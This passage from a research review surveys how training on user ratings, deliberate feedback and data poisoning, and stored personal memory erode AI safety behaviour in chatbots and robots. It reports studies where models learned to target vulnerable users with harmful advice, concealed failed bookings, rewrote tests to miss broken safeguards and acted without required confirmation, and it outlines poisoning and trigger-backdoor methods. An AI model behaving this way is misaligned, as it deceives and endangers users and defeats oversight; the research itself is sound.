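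In the healthcare studies, people followed a robot's instructions more than a tablet's, so a robot's physical presence could strengthen its influence. In the false-label experiment, however, people picked up less of the network's bias when they thought it was a person, perhaps because they expect machines to be better at this sort of task. A robot whose owner sees it as a companion might therefore pass on less bias than one whose owner sees it as a precise instrument.

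## How training for user approval weakens safety rules

People sometimes reward a system for giving them bad advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

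An operator who retrains a shared model on such ratings will reward the flattery and may also weaken the safety rules trained into the model. If gamblers give a thumbs-down whenever the model declines to encourage their gambling, each round of training makes it a little less likely to decline.

### Four simulated settings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training for user approval could weaken safety rules. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held many short conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth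 as thumbs-down, trained the model on both sets with one pass of KTO, and used the updated model in the next round. They stopped when the ratings levelled off and kept the version with the highest ratings, as a company probably would.

The conversations came from four settings, with about 130,000 different opening situations between them:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
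|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling, drug use or theft | Encourage the urge and leave out the consequences |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing that the booking system had failed | Report a booking that didn't exist, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky first step, such as trying online gambling | The pleasant experience they had after going ahead | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
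| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called this a "temporary loan" and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, which surprised the researchers. KTO can only reinforce replies that the model already produces, and the original model behaved well in most of these conversations. Small differences between mostly acceptable replies were apparently enough for training to produce the harmful behaviour. The same thing happened with three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

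### Why 2% of users can be enough

In those first runs every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is implausible for therapy because many people would rate an honest answer higher. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Each user had a profile similar to the notes a memory feature might keep, and the vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

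The average rating that training tries to raise shows why:

R = 0.98r₁ + 0.02r₂

Here r₁ is the average rating from ordinary users and r₂ the average from vulnerable ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary users give good advice 8 out of 10 and harmful advice 2, while vulnerable users give good advice 4 and harmful advice 9. The model could then follow one of three policies:

- Good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92
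- Harmful advice for everyone: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14
- Harmful advice for vulnerable users only: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02

A model that can't tell the two groups apart has to treat everyone alike, so the ordinary users' ratings protect the vulnerable users as well. If it can tell them apart, it can raise r₂ without affecting r₁, and it earns the highest score by targeting the vulnerable users. The gain is only 0.1, but no other rating offsets it. If vulnerable users make up a smaller share, the gain shrinks but stays positive.

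Real cues are imperfect. With the same numbers, harmful advice gains 5 points if the user is vulnerable and loses 6 if not, so giving it raises the expected score once the chance that this user is vulnerable exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. If half of all users are vulnerable, a weak cue is enough to pass that threshold. If only 2% are, the cue has to be about 59 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. A single message will rarely contain such a strong cue, but a detailed user model might.

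Williams and colleagues tested several kinds of cue that a model could use to identify vulnerable users, who made up half of each population. In one test, the user profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles called people gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" initially made the safety-trained model more careful. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by talking to them. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others, who had never rewarded harm.

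In a real product, the weights in the formula would be shares of votes rather than shares of users. If vulnerable people made up 2% of users and voted three times as often as everyone else, they would cast nearly 6% of the votes.

The researchers also had one trained model write out its reasoning before answering. They tested it twice with the same user, a man three days off methamphetamine who feared he would lose his job because of exhaustion. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model recommended taking a small dose to get through the week. When his profile described him as willing to examine his addiction, it offered other ways to cope. The written reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This is weak evidence of intent, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, but it suggests that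 developers can't count on finding an admission there.

### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues continued safety training by mixing standard safety data into every round, but harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when this data made up 75% of the total.

The researchers also used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

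The most worrying result came from the booking setting. Filtering stopped the model from inventing bookings by removing the reward for doing so, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training still rewarded this behaviour because the filter missed it, even though the researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding an error counted as deception. Users would eventually have discovered a false booking, but they may never suspect that they were talked out of a trip.

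Standard safety tests didn't reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests. One measures whether a model changes a quiz answer to suit the user's guess, and the other measures whether it praises work more when the user says they like it or wrote it. A third test measured how often the model completed unfinished sentences in a toxic way. The scores often didn't change, even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

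The tests missed the behaviour because their prompts contained no sign of a vulnerable user. The harm spread beyond the exact situations used in training, since the model trained to give risky advice also lied consistently about bookings. Adding safety data improved the test scores but left the therapy model about as harmful as before, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the remedy had worked. Checking the model on conversations like those it trained on is more promising. This exposed the open encouragement in therapy but often missed the subtler steering, and outsiders usually can't access such conversations.

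Williams and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They did not test on real users, because repeatedly releasing such models to the public would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Some scenarios were unrealistic, with a booking system that always failed and risky choices that reliably led to pleasant experiences. The conversations were also very short, because training on exchanges of up to ten turns was unstable. The experiments show that ordinary preference tuning can produce targeted harm, but they do not measure how often it does. The researchers point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, but this evidence is circumstantial.

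### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a deployed model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI, as well as complimenting users excessively, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This is a less dramatic version of what happened in the simulations. The developers kept the rule against flattery but added another source of reward, which reduced the rule's share of the total.

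Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The results looked good, but the test counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the test results look good. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

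The account is good evidence that approval-based checks can miss a problem in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the problem, because it is an early assessment by the company responsible and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

### How strongly people reward agreement

The evidence that user ratings reward flattery is mixed. *Social Sycophancy* (2025) reported that preference datasets, the collections of human choices used in preference tuning, reward flattering answers. A later, larger analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separated cases in which the user was right from cases in which agreement was a mistake. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of votes and the less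 agreeable one in 20%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right.

The exceptions matter for safety. When users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer on Chatbot Arena rose to 23 percentage points. In a dataset built to capture diverse values, with annotators from five countries, the margin was slightly negative. Whether training rewards flattery can therefore depend on who gives the ratings and what the operator asks them to judge. Developers who choose their raters carefully may be able to avoid rewarding it, but those who train on whatever clicks they receive have less assurance. A weak average preference for agreeable answers also doesn't rule out a strong one in a small group.

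*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. When beliefs were at stake, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. Potentially distorting conversations were most common in relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with around 5% in health and wellness. Confirmed harm was much rarer. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative, and many quickly regretted it. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have counted as a success in the training data.

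### When the model knows who is asking

Most recent studies measure how a finished model responds to information about its user, without further training. These results matter here because such information could serve as the cue needed for targeting.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim, and measured how often the models failed to challenge claims that needed correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another user's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

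With real people the increase was sometimes much larger. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from an online forum whose readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person was in the wrong. The profiles raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but not significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The raw conversations had much smaller effects on the first three models. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference.

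None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. The near-zero result for Claude 4.6 Opus shows that a model can use a profile without becoming much more agreeable.

### Whether this holds for robots

Direct evidence on robots is scarce. *Robotic Sycophancy*, a 2026 review in the University of Cambridge's repository, found 23 relevant studies. It warns that social robots running on sycophantic language models could sway people's decisions and encourage them to trust the robot too much. The review sets out what researchers should measure and how, as groundwork for future experiments.

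A robot built on a language model would probably inherit the model's tendency to yield to users in conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency with 266 people and 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. They instructed GPT-4o to argue against each participant's view for at least ten minutes. One group debated a standard chatbot, another debated one that knew their background and opinions, and a control group read a fixed statement.

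Participants' opinions moved by 0.87 points on a five-point scale with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one, hardly more than the 0.75 in the control group. The chatbots' positions moved more, by 1.19 points for the standard one and 1.48 for the personalised one, mostly towards the participant. Participants' logical arguments, emotional appeals and personal stories each preceded a shift in the chatbot's position about 40% of the time. Participants noticed that the gap between their views and the chatbot's had narrowed, but underestimated how much.

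Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts, but the two chatbots differed by only 0.29 points, which could easily be chance given how widely the scores varied. The evidence that both chatbots shifted is much stronger. They did so without any retraining, and they moved away from a position the developers had written into their instructions. Changing one's mind after a good argument is reasonable in a debate about GPS trackers, but a care robot instructed not to help a patient skip medication should not soften after hearing a moving story.

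Some of the warmth that designers want from a companion robot may add to the problem. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 people rated chatbot conversations, and perceived sycophancy consistently went together with perceived empathy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking guides for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for a guide that rewarded flattery. A small model trained on these guides agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on guides that favoured the opposite values. The increase is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it.

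Users can often check a robot's work more easily than a chatbot's. Someone who asks for a glass of water knows whether it arrived, so the robot gains little by pretending. The booking result is more relevant to tasks the user can't check, such as alerting a nurse. Implicit feedback could make the problem worse, because a smile or a longer session is even weaker evidence than a thumbs-up that the robot did the right thing. Suppose a rehabilitation robot learns from patients' faces, and patients look happier when it cuts painful exercises short. It could learn to end sessions early without any patient asking. This training wouldn't change a force limit in a separate motor controller, but it might remove a learned habit of insisting on the full session.

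If a robot learns from a single household and its only user is vulnerable, R equals r₂, and there are no other users whose ratings could discourage the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the effects to get worse when each user has a separate adapter, the kind of add-on that Kongsilp's agent retrained every night. The damage would at least be limited to that user.

Unlike chatbots, robots can check some of what people tell them. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing When to Yield* that research on correcting robots through speech has usually assumed that the person is right. Their simulated household agent instead treats a correction as a claim to test. When a simulated user says that the saltshaker is in a certain cabinet, the agent can accept this, reject it, ask again, or open the cabinet and look. When its observations were complete and accurate, the agent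 judged every correction correctly by always looking. A version that required less work, and also used general knowledge of where objects are usually kept, was right almost 99% of the time. The tests used only text and only claims that an inspection could settle, which excludes questions such as whether a patient will regret skipping an exercise.

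## How hostile feedback can retrain a shared model

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, simulated users led models astray unintentionally, by giving high ratings to replies that pleased them. In feedback poisoning, someone deliberately uses feedback to teach a system behaviour its operator does not want. If the model is shared, that behaviour can affect every user.

### What Tay did and didn't learn

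The best-known story about hostile users teaching a machine is about Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the speech of a young American, and Microsoft said the chatbot would learn from its conversations. Within hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay*, a report on the company's apology.

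Much of the abuse involved no learning. Tay had a function that repeated whatever a user dictated after the words "repeat after me". In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a security analyst who had reviewed tens of thousands of the tweets attributed almost all the offensive ones to dictation. Users then posted screenshots that left out the dictation, so the lines looked like Tay's own. The post also cites the researcher Russell Thomas, who concluded that Tay ran partly on an open-source library of fixed chatbot rules and that Microsoft had failed to remove the repeat rule.

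Dictation doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive remarks. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. The Future of Life Institute took Tay's unprompted remarks as a sign that it had learned from the trolls. But New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* points out that Microsoft had built Tay's language on public data and material by comedians, so an offensive answer could have come from text Tay learned from before its launch. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had learned from its users, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Tay is therefore weak evidence that strangers can retrain a public bot, though it is a good example of them making one say terrible things.

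### What an ordinary user controls

Hillel and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what a hostile user could do to a model whose operator retrains it on user feedback. They assumed that the attacker could do only what any customer can, which is to write any prompt and give the reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The model always wrote the reply, and the attacker had no access to the training run.

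Most earlier poisoning studies assumed a more powerful attacker, such as one who could write the model's replies as well as the prompts. Their results don't automatically apply to someone who has only a chat window or a robot with two buttons.

A user who can reward only what the model already says can still do harm. The user words a request so that the model sometimes gives an unwanted reply and sometimes an ordinary one, then upvotes the unwanted reply and downvotes the ordinary one. These votes turn the unwanted reply into training data, whereas Tay's users stopped once the bot had said their sentence.

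A simplified case with only two possible replies shows why the wording matters. Let p be the probability that the model gives the unwanted reply. At the start of KTO training, an upvote for that reply pushes the model towards it by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because a reply that is already likely has less room to rise. The attacker gets to cast this upvote with probability p. A downvote for the ordinary reply pushes the model the same way by an amount proportional to p, and the attacker gets to cast it with probability 1 − p. The expected push from one rated exchange is therefore:

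push ∝ p(1 − p)

The effect of each exchange is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives the unwanted reply. It is greatest when p is one half, which makes p(1 − p) 0.25. If the model gives the unwanted reply only 1% of the time, p(1 − p) falls to about 0.01, so each exchange has roughly a twenty-fifth of the effect.

Hillel and colleagues found that suitable wording could bring p close to one half. The small open model Qwen 2.5-7B gave the unwanted reply in 47% of attempts, and the similar-sized Zephyr-7B gave it in 68%. GPT-5, a much stronger model, gave it in 43%, but the researchers tested it only on this step and did not retrain it.

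To have much effect, the attack must change the model's answers to prompts other than the attacker's odd request. This can happen because the same parameters produce the model's answers to every prompt, so making a statement more likely after that request can also make it more likely after a plain question on the same subject. The attack worked better when the attacker's request included the plain question.

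### Invented animals, false news and insecure code

In their main experiments, Hillel and colleagues retrained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 (10%) were poisoned, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. They tried to make the model treat invented animals as real, present false financial news as true (such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index), and routinely write code that skips the check on a website's security certificate. Skipping this check would let an eavesdropper intercept the data.

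The researchers first measured how much preference tuning could change the model's answers if the attacker had privileged access. They put the false answers directly into the training data and marked them as liked, so there was no need to coax the model into producing them. They then repeated the experiment with an attacker who had only an ordinary user's access. The table gives the share of poisoned answers after training, first when the model had to choose between two given answers and then when it answered freely.

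| Condition | Choice of two answers | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary user, invented animals | 51% or 65%, depending on the wording (5% before) | No lasting effect |
| Ordinary user, false financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No lasting effect |
| Ordinary user, insecure code | 53% | 60% |

An attacker with privileged access can do far more than an ordinary user, especially to change the model's free-form answers. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples, the model still went back to its original answers when someone asked about an invented animal or the markets. In a preliminary run where half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave poisoned free-form answers 16% of the time, but few attackers could supply half of a product's feedback.

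The two-answer figures also need careful reading, because random guessing would score 50%. The rise from 5% to 51% may mean that the attack stopped the model favouring the right answer without making it favour the false one. The 65% and 80.7% figures are harder to explain that way.

Insecure code is the most worrying result because it appeared in free-form answers, which is how people use a coding assistant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts what it knows. If so, hostile feedback can change a model's habits more easily than its factual knowledge, and much of what a robot learns from feedback is habit.

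The model's general ability barely changed. On TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many school and university subjects, it scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the privileged attack, and around 60% after the ordinary-user attack with invented animals. An operator who checked only such scores before a release would have seen nothing wrong.

When the researchers used DPO instead of KTO, the attack's figures were only 11% with two answers and 5% with free answers. They describe this as comparable to KTO, which seems to overstate the similarity. The attack's effect may depend a good deal on the training method.

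### Whether honest users dilute an attacker

Thousands of honest users may not outweigh one hostile user if they rate replies to different questions. In the two-reply example, honest ratings cancel hostile ones on the same question. With *a* hostile ratings and *h* honest ones, the push towards the unwanted reply is proportional to (*a* − *h*)*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the numbers are equal. But an honest rating of a cake recipe does almost nothing to counter a false claim about the stock market, because it changes the model in a largely unrelated direction.

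Hillel and colleagues ran their own dilution test, using false financial news and the two-answer format. A hundred poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the researchers mixed these with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poison. Their explanation is much the same. The ordinary examples came from a general-purpose dataset, so few are likely to have dealt with the same news. In a real product, some users would ask about the market and downvote a false report of a crash if they knew it was false.

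Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present is called a backdoor. A hundred documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

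In a test more relevant to ethical constraints, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples in which a trigger turned a refusal into compliance with a harmful request. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

An attacker in these experiments writes both the request and the harmful answer, but an ordinary user can't write the answer. A secret trigger also makes the attack easier, because no clean example shows the model responding normally to it. In another test, a backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

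*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a malicious RLHF annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. Like an ordinary user, this annotator controls the prompts and the ratings but not the replies. Poisoning 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the total, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer reply from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present.

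The chat model that learned from this reward model was much harder to corrupt. For models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the attack needed about 5% of the comparisons, more than 2,000. One likely reason is that, in this stage of training, the chat model has to produce a harmful reply itself before the reward model can reward it.

Rando and Tramèr also found signs that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. Two passes through data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass through data with 5%, even though the two passes exposed the model to more poisoned prompts. This test is indirect because the amount of clean data hardly changed, whereas Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold. Both results can be right if the number of poisoned examples matters most when the attacker supplies the bad answer, and the share matters more when the model has to find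 it.

If the operator of a large product trains on a million ratings at a time, an attacker who needs 5% of them must supply 50,000, while one who needs a fixed number might manage with a few hundred. Hillel and colleagues' result suggests that a few hundred could be enough for some behaviours, but their test stopped at 10,000 clean examples. Relying only on honest ratings to dilute hostile ones would be unsafe.

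### Whether ratings can remove an ethical constraint

Hillel and colleagues changed what a model said about the world and how it wrote code. They did not try to make it answer requests it would normally refuse. Leaving a certificate check out of code is bad security practice, but it doesn't break a rule about which requests to refuse.

Refusals should be harder to change by rating alone. A model with good safety training almost never gives the forbidden reply, so p is close to zero and the attacker has very few such replies to upvote. An attacker could try to raise p by first tricking the model into complying, but that would rely on a second weakness.

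Rando and Tramèr's experiment comes closest to such an attack. When the attack succeeded, the secret word made the model comply with harmful requests, even on topics that the poisoned examples had not covered. A narrower attack that used only requests about murder succeeded with 3% of the data poisoned, but spread little to other topics. In both cases, the rule against complying with harmful requests still applied to everyone who didn't use the word. An attacker who wanted to remove the rule for all users would have to do without the secret word, and every honest safety rating would then count against the attack.

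Other studies have weakened safety with small amounts of poisoned data, but gave the attacker more access. *SAFER* (2025) used the reward model's internal features to find the labels in a preference dataset most relevant to safety, then flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the dataset's labels. The reward model became worse at judging safety, while its judgement of ordinary chat held up fairly well. An ordinary user can't search the dataset for labels to flip.

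*GREAT* (2025) used emotional remarks as triggers. With 1% of the preference data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave some harmful answers when a request came with an angry or sarcastic aside. These are sample answers, so they don't show how often the attack worked. Such a trigger could be more dangerous than a secret word because a frustrated user might set it off by accident.

More recently, *Bait* (2026) reported that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, stopped refusing a question about a cyberattack after reinforcement learning with a harmful reward. Training can clearly remove refusals, but whoever sets the reward, rather than a customer, controls that training.

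Williams and colleagues' simulations are the best evidence that ordinary ratings can weaken safety training, but when few users rewarded harm, the model behaved harmfully mainly towards those users. An organised group might therefore be able to make the model less likely to refuse certain requests from people who resemble its members. None of these experiments shows a single user removing an ethical constraint for everybody through ratings alone.

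### When a fleet of robots would be exposed

The clearest poisoning experiments on robots use demonstrations, which are recordings of a person guiding the robot through a task. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Developers often collect the demonstrations from many contributors, and *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) warns that these models learn from them without any explicit check on what the movements mean. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how a poisoned dataset can also plant harmful behaviour through services that fine-tune a robot model on a customer's own data, even if the customer has no access to the full model.

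In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested such an attack on a real robot arm that had to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. They added three recordings, in which the instruction contained a trigger word and the arm held one fixed position, to 320 clean ones. After training, whenever the instruction contained the trigger word, the arm went to the fixed position and never completed the task. Without the word it succeeded about half the time, the same as before the attack, so an owner would have had no reason to suspect it.

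A single poisoned recording reduced the success rate with the trigger word to 6.7%. The unfamiliar word itself caused part of this drop, since it lowered an unpoisoned model's success rate to 27.8%. Bühler and Schutera calculate that the share of poison in their three-recording attack would correspond to about 230 recordings in a community collection of 22,900. They did not determine whether an attacker would need that many or only a few, and they tested only one robot arm and one task.

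Someone who contributes a demonstration decides exactly how the robot moves, while someone who rates it can only react. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, studied poisoned ratings on simulated robot-control tasks. In their set-up, several raters compare pairs of movements, and the software learns a reward from their choices. The standard method treats all raters as equally reliable:

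P(a rater prefers movement i to movement j) = σ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the learned rewards for the two movements, and σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A hostile rater who always picks the worse movement gives a signal as consistent as an honest rater's, but in the opposite direction. In the experiments, the standard method collapsed under this feedback even though most raters were honest. Hosseini and colleagues did better by learning how far to trust each rater, which requires knowing who gave each rating. Their method also needs an honest majority, because the same choices would fit equally well if the reward were reversed and the honest and hostile raters were swapped.

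This is good evidence that, in principle, poisoned ratings can spoil robot learning. But the hostile raters systematically rated against the correct reward, which should make them easier to spot than an attacker who rates honestly except in one kind of situation.

An attack like Hillel and colleagues' could work on real robots only if the company used ratings to retrain a shared model, not just to update separate user models or personal memories. The attacker would also have to supply enough of the ratings. In an invented example, a company runs 500 hospital delivery robots and collects 20 ratings from each every month. One person who supplied an extra 100 ratings would account for about 1% of that month's total, the same share as in Hillel and colleagues' dilution test.

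An attacker can also reward unwanted behaviour, such as brushing past people, only if the robots sometimes show it. If separate motor software always keeps the robots a metre away from people, the attacker has no close passes to upvote. Rating a robot is also slower than rating a chatbot, because the robot has to act first. At three minutes a trip, 100 ratings would take five hours. If the robots learned from facial expressions, the attacker could fake those, as Cui and colleagues warned, and wouldn't need access to the rating buttons.

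The company would also have to miss the attack in its checks. It might not notice that one account had sent 100 similar ratings, and a test of ordinary deliveries could look normal, just as Bühler and Schutera's arm worked normally without the trigger word.

Finally, the attack would work only if honest users gave few ratings in the same situation. Patients and staff see a delivery robot pass them all day, so their ratings would strongly counteract an attempt to make it pass too close. Far fewer people would rate how it behaves during a fire alarm or when a confused patient blocks its way. A few hostile ratings could have the most influence in these rare situations, where a mistake may also be especially dangerous.

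## How stored personal memory makes an agent less safe

Personal memory can make an agent less safe even if its operator never retrains the shared model, because what the agent saves about a user becomes part of the model's input in later sessions.

### From a remark to an action

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied this process in six recent language models, five of them from Anthropic. In one simulation, a user asks an agent to delete some benchmark results. The agent can't undo the deletion, so it asks whether to go ahead, and the user replies, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent then writes itself a note that this user does not want to confirm actions.

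In a later session, the software loads the note and the user asks the agent to cancel someone's Wednesday care visit because family will be there that day. According to the record, the visit includes a medication prompt and eye drops, and the son who will be there has no training in giving them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cancelled the visit without checking first in ten runs without the note, but it cancelled without comment in all ten runs with it.

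Something can go wrong at each stage between the remark and the cancelled visit:

| Stage | In this example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user waives confirmation for one deletion | The remark may be a joke, apply only that day or come from someone else |
| Writing | The agent turns the remark into a general rule | The note may go further than the user did, or include text an attacker planted |
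| Storage | The note outlasts the chore | It may become outdated or lose its link to the person who said it |
| Retrieval | The software loads the note for the care visit | A memory from one situation may become evidence in another |
| Action | The agent cancels without checking | The model may treat the memory as permission, or as proof that a request is harmless |

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent summarises or reorganises its stored memories, it can change whom a statement belongs to and what the agent may use it for.

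Liang and colleagues created their notes from 20 minor coding chores, then tested the agents on simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In 200 of these, the agent should have asked the user before acting. The rate at which Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking rose from less than 1% with no memory to about 80% with a note. It rose from about 8% to 39% for Sonnet 5, and from about 1% to 5% for Fable 5, the strongest model they tested. The notes were about as harmful in everyday tasks as in coding tasks, although they all came from coding.

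Much of the problem began when the agents wrote the notes. In an audit of 599 notes, 93% recorded a broader permission than the user had given. More careful notes would not be enough, because Sonnet 4.6 still acted without asking in about a third of cases when it received the original transcript instead of its own note. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose this failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

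Agents also apply other useful lessons where they don't fit. After ten sessions in which the right repair was to update an outdated software test, Sonnet 5 altered correct tests so that they no longer detected broken safeguards in 82% of attempts, compared with 3% without memory. When notes recorded that a user had been hurt by careless praise and wanted strict feedback, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A tutoring robot with such a note might mark down a child's correct work.

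### When a harmless memory excuses a harmful request

Stored memories can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, define intent legitimation as a failure in which harmless personal memories lead a model to infer a harmless purpose behind a harmful request and comply with it. In their example, an agent without memory refuses a harmful request, but an agent that remembers the user's hiking trips interprets the same request as a question about campfires and answers it.

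Their test, PS-Bench, gives ten invented users long histories of ordinary conversations about hobbies, work and plans. The researchers sent harmful requests from five established safety tests to two versions of each agent. Both versions used the same language model and basic instructions, but only one could retrieve memories, three at a time. An automatic detector, checked against human judgements, counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request and gave details someone could use.

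The researchers tested five memory frameworks, software that decides what to save and retrieve, with five language models. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer without memory, with the framework that raised the rate least, and with the one that raised it most.

| Model | No memory | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
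| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) |

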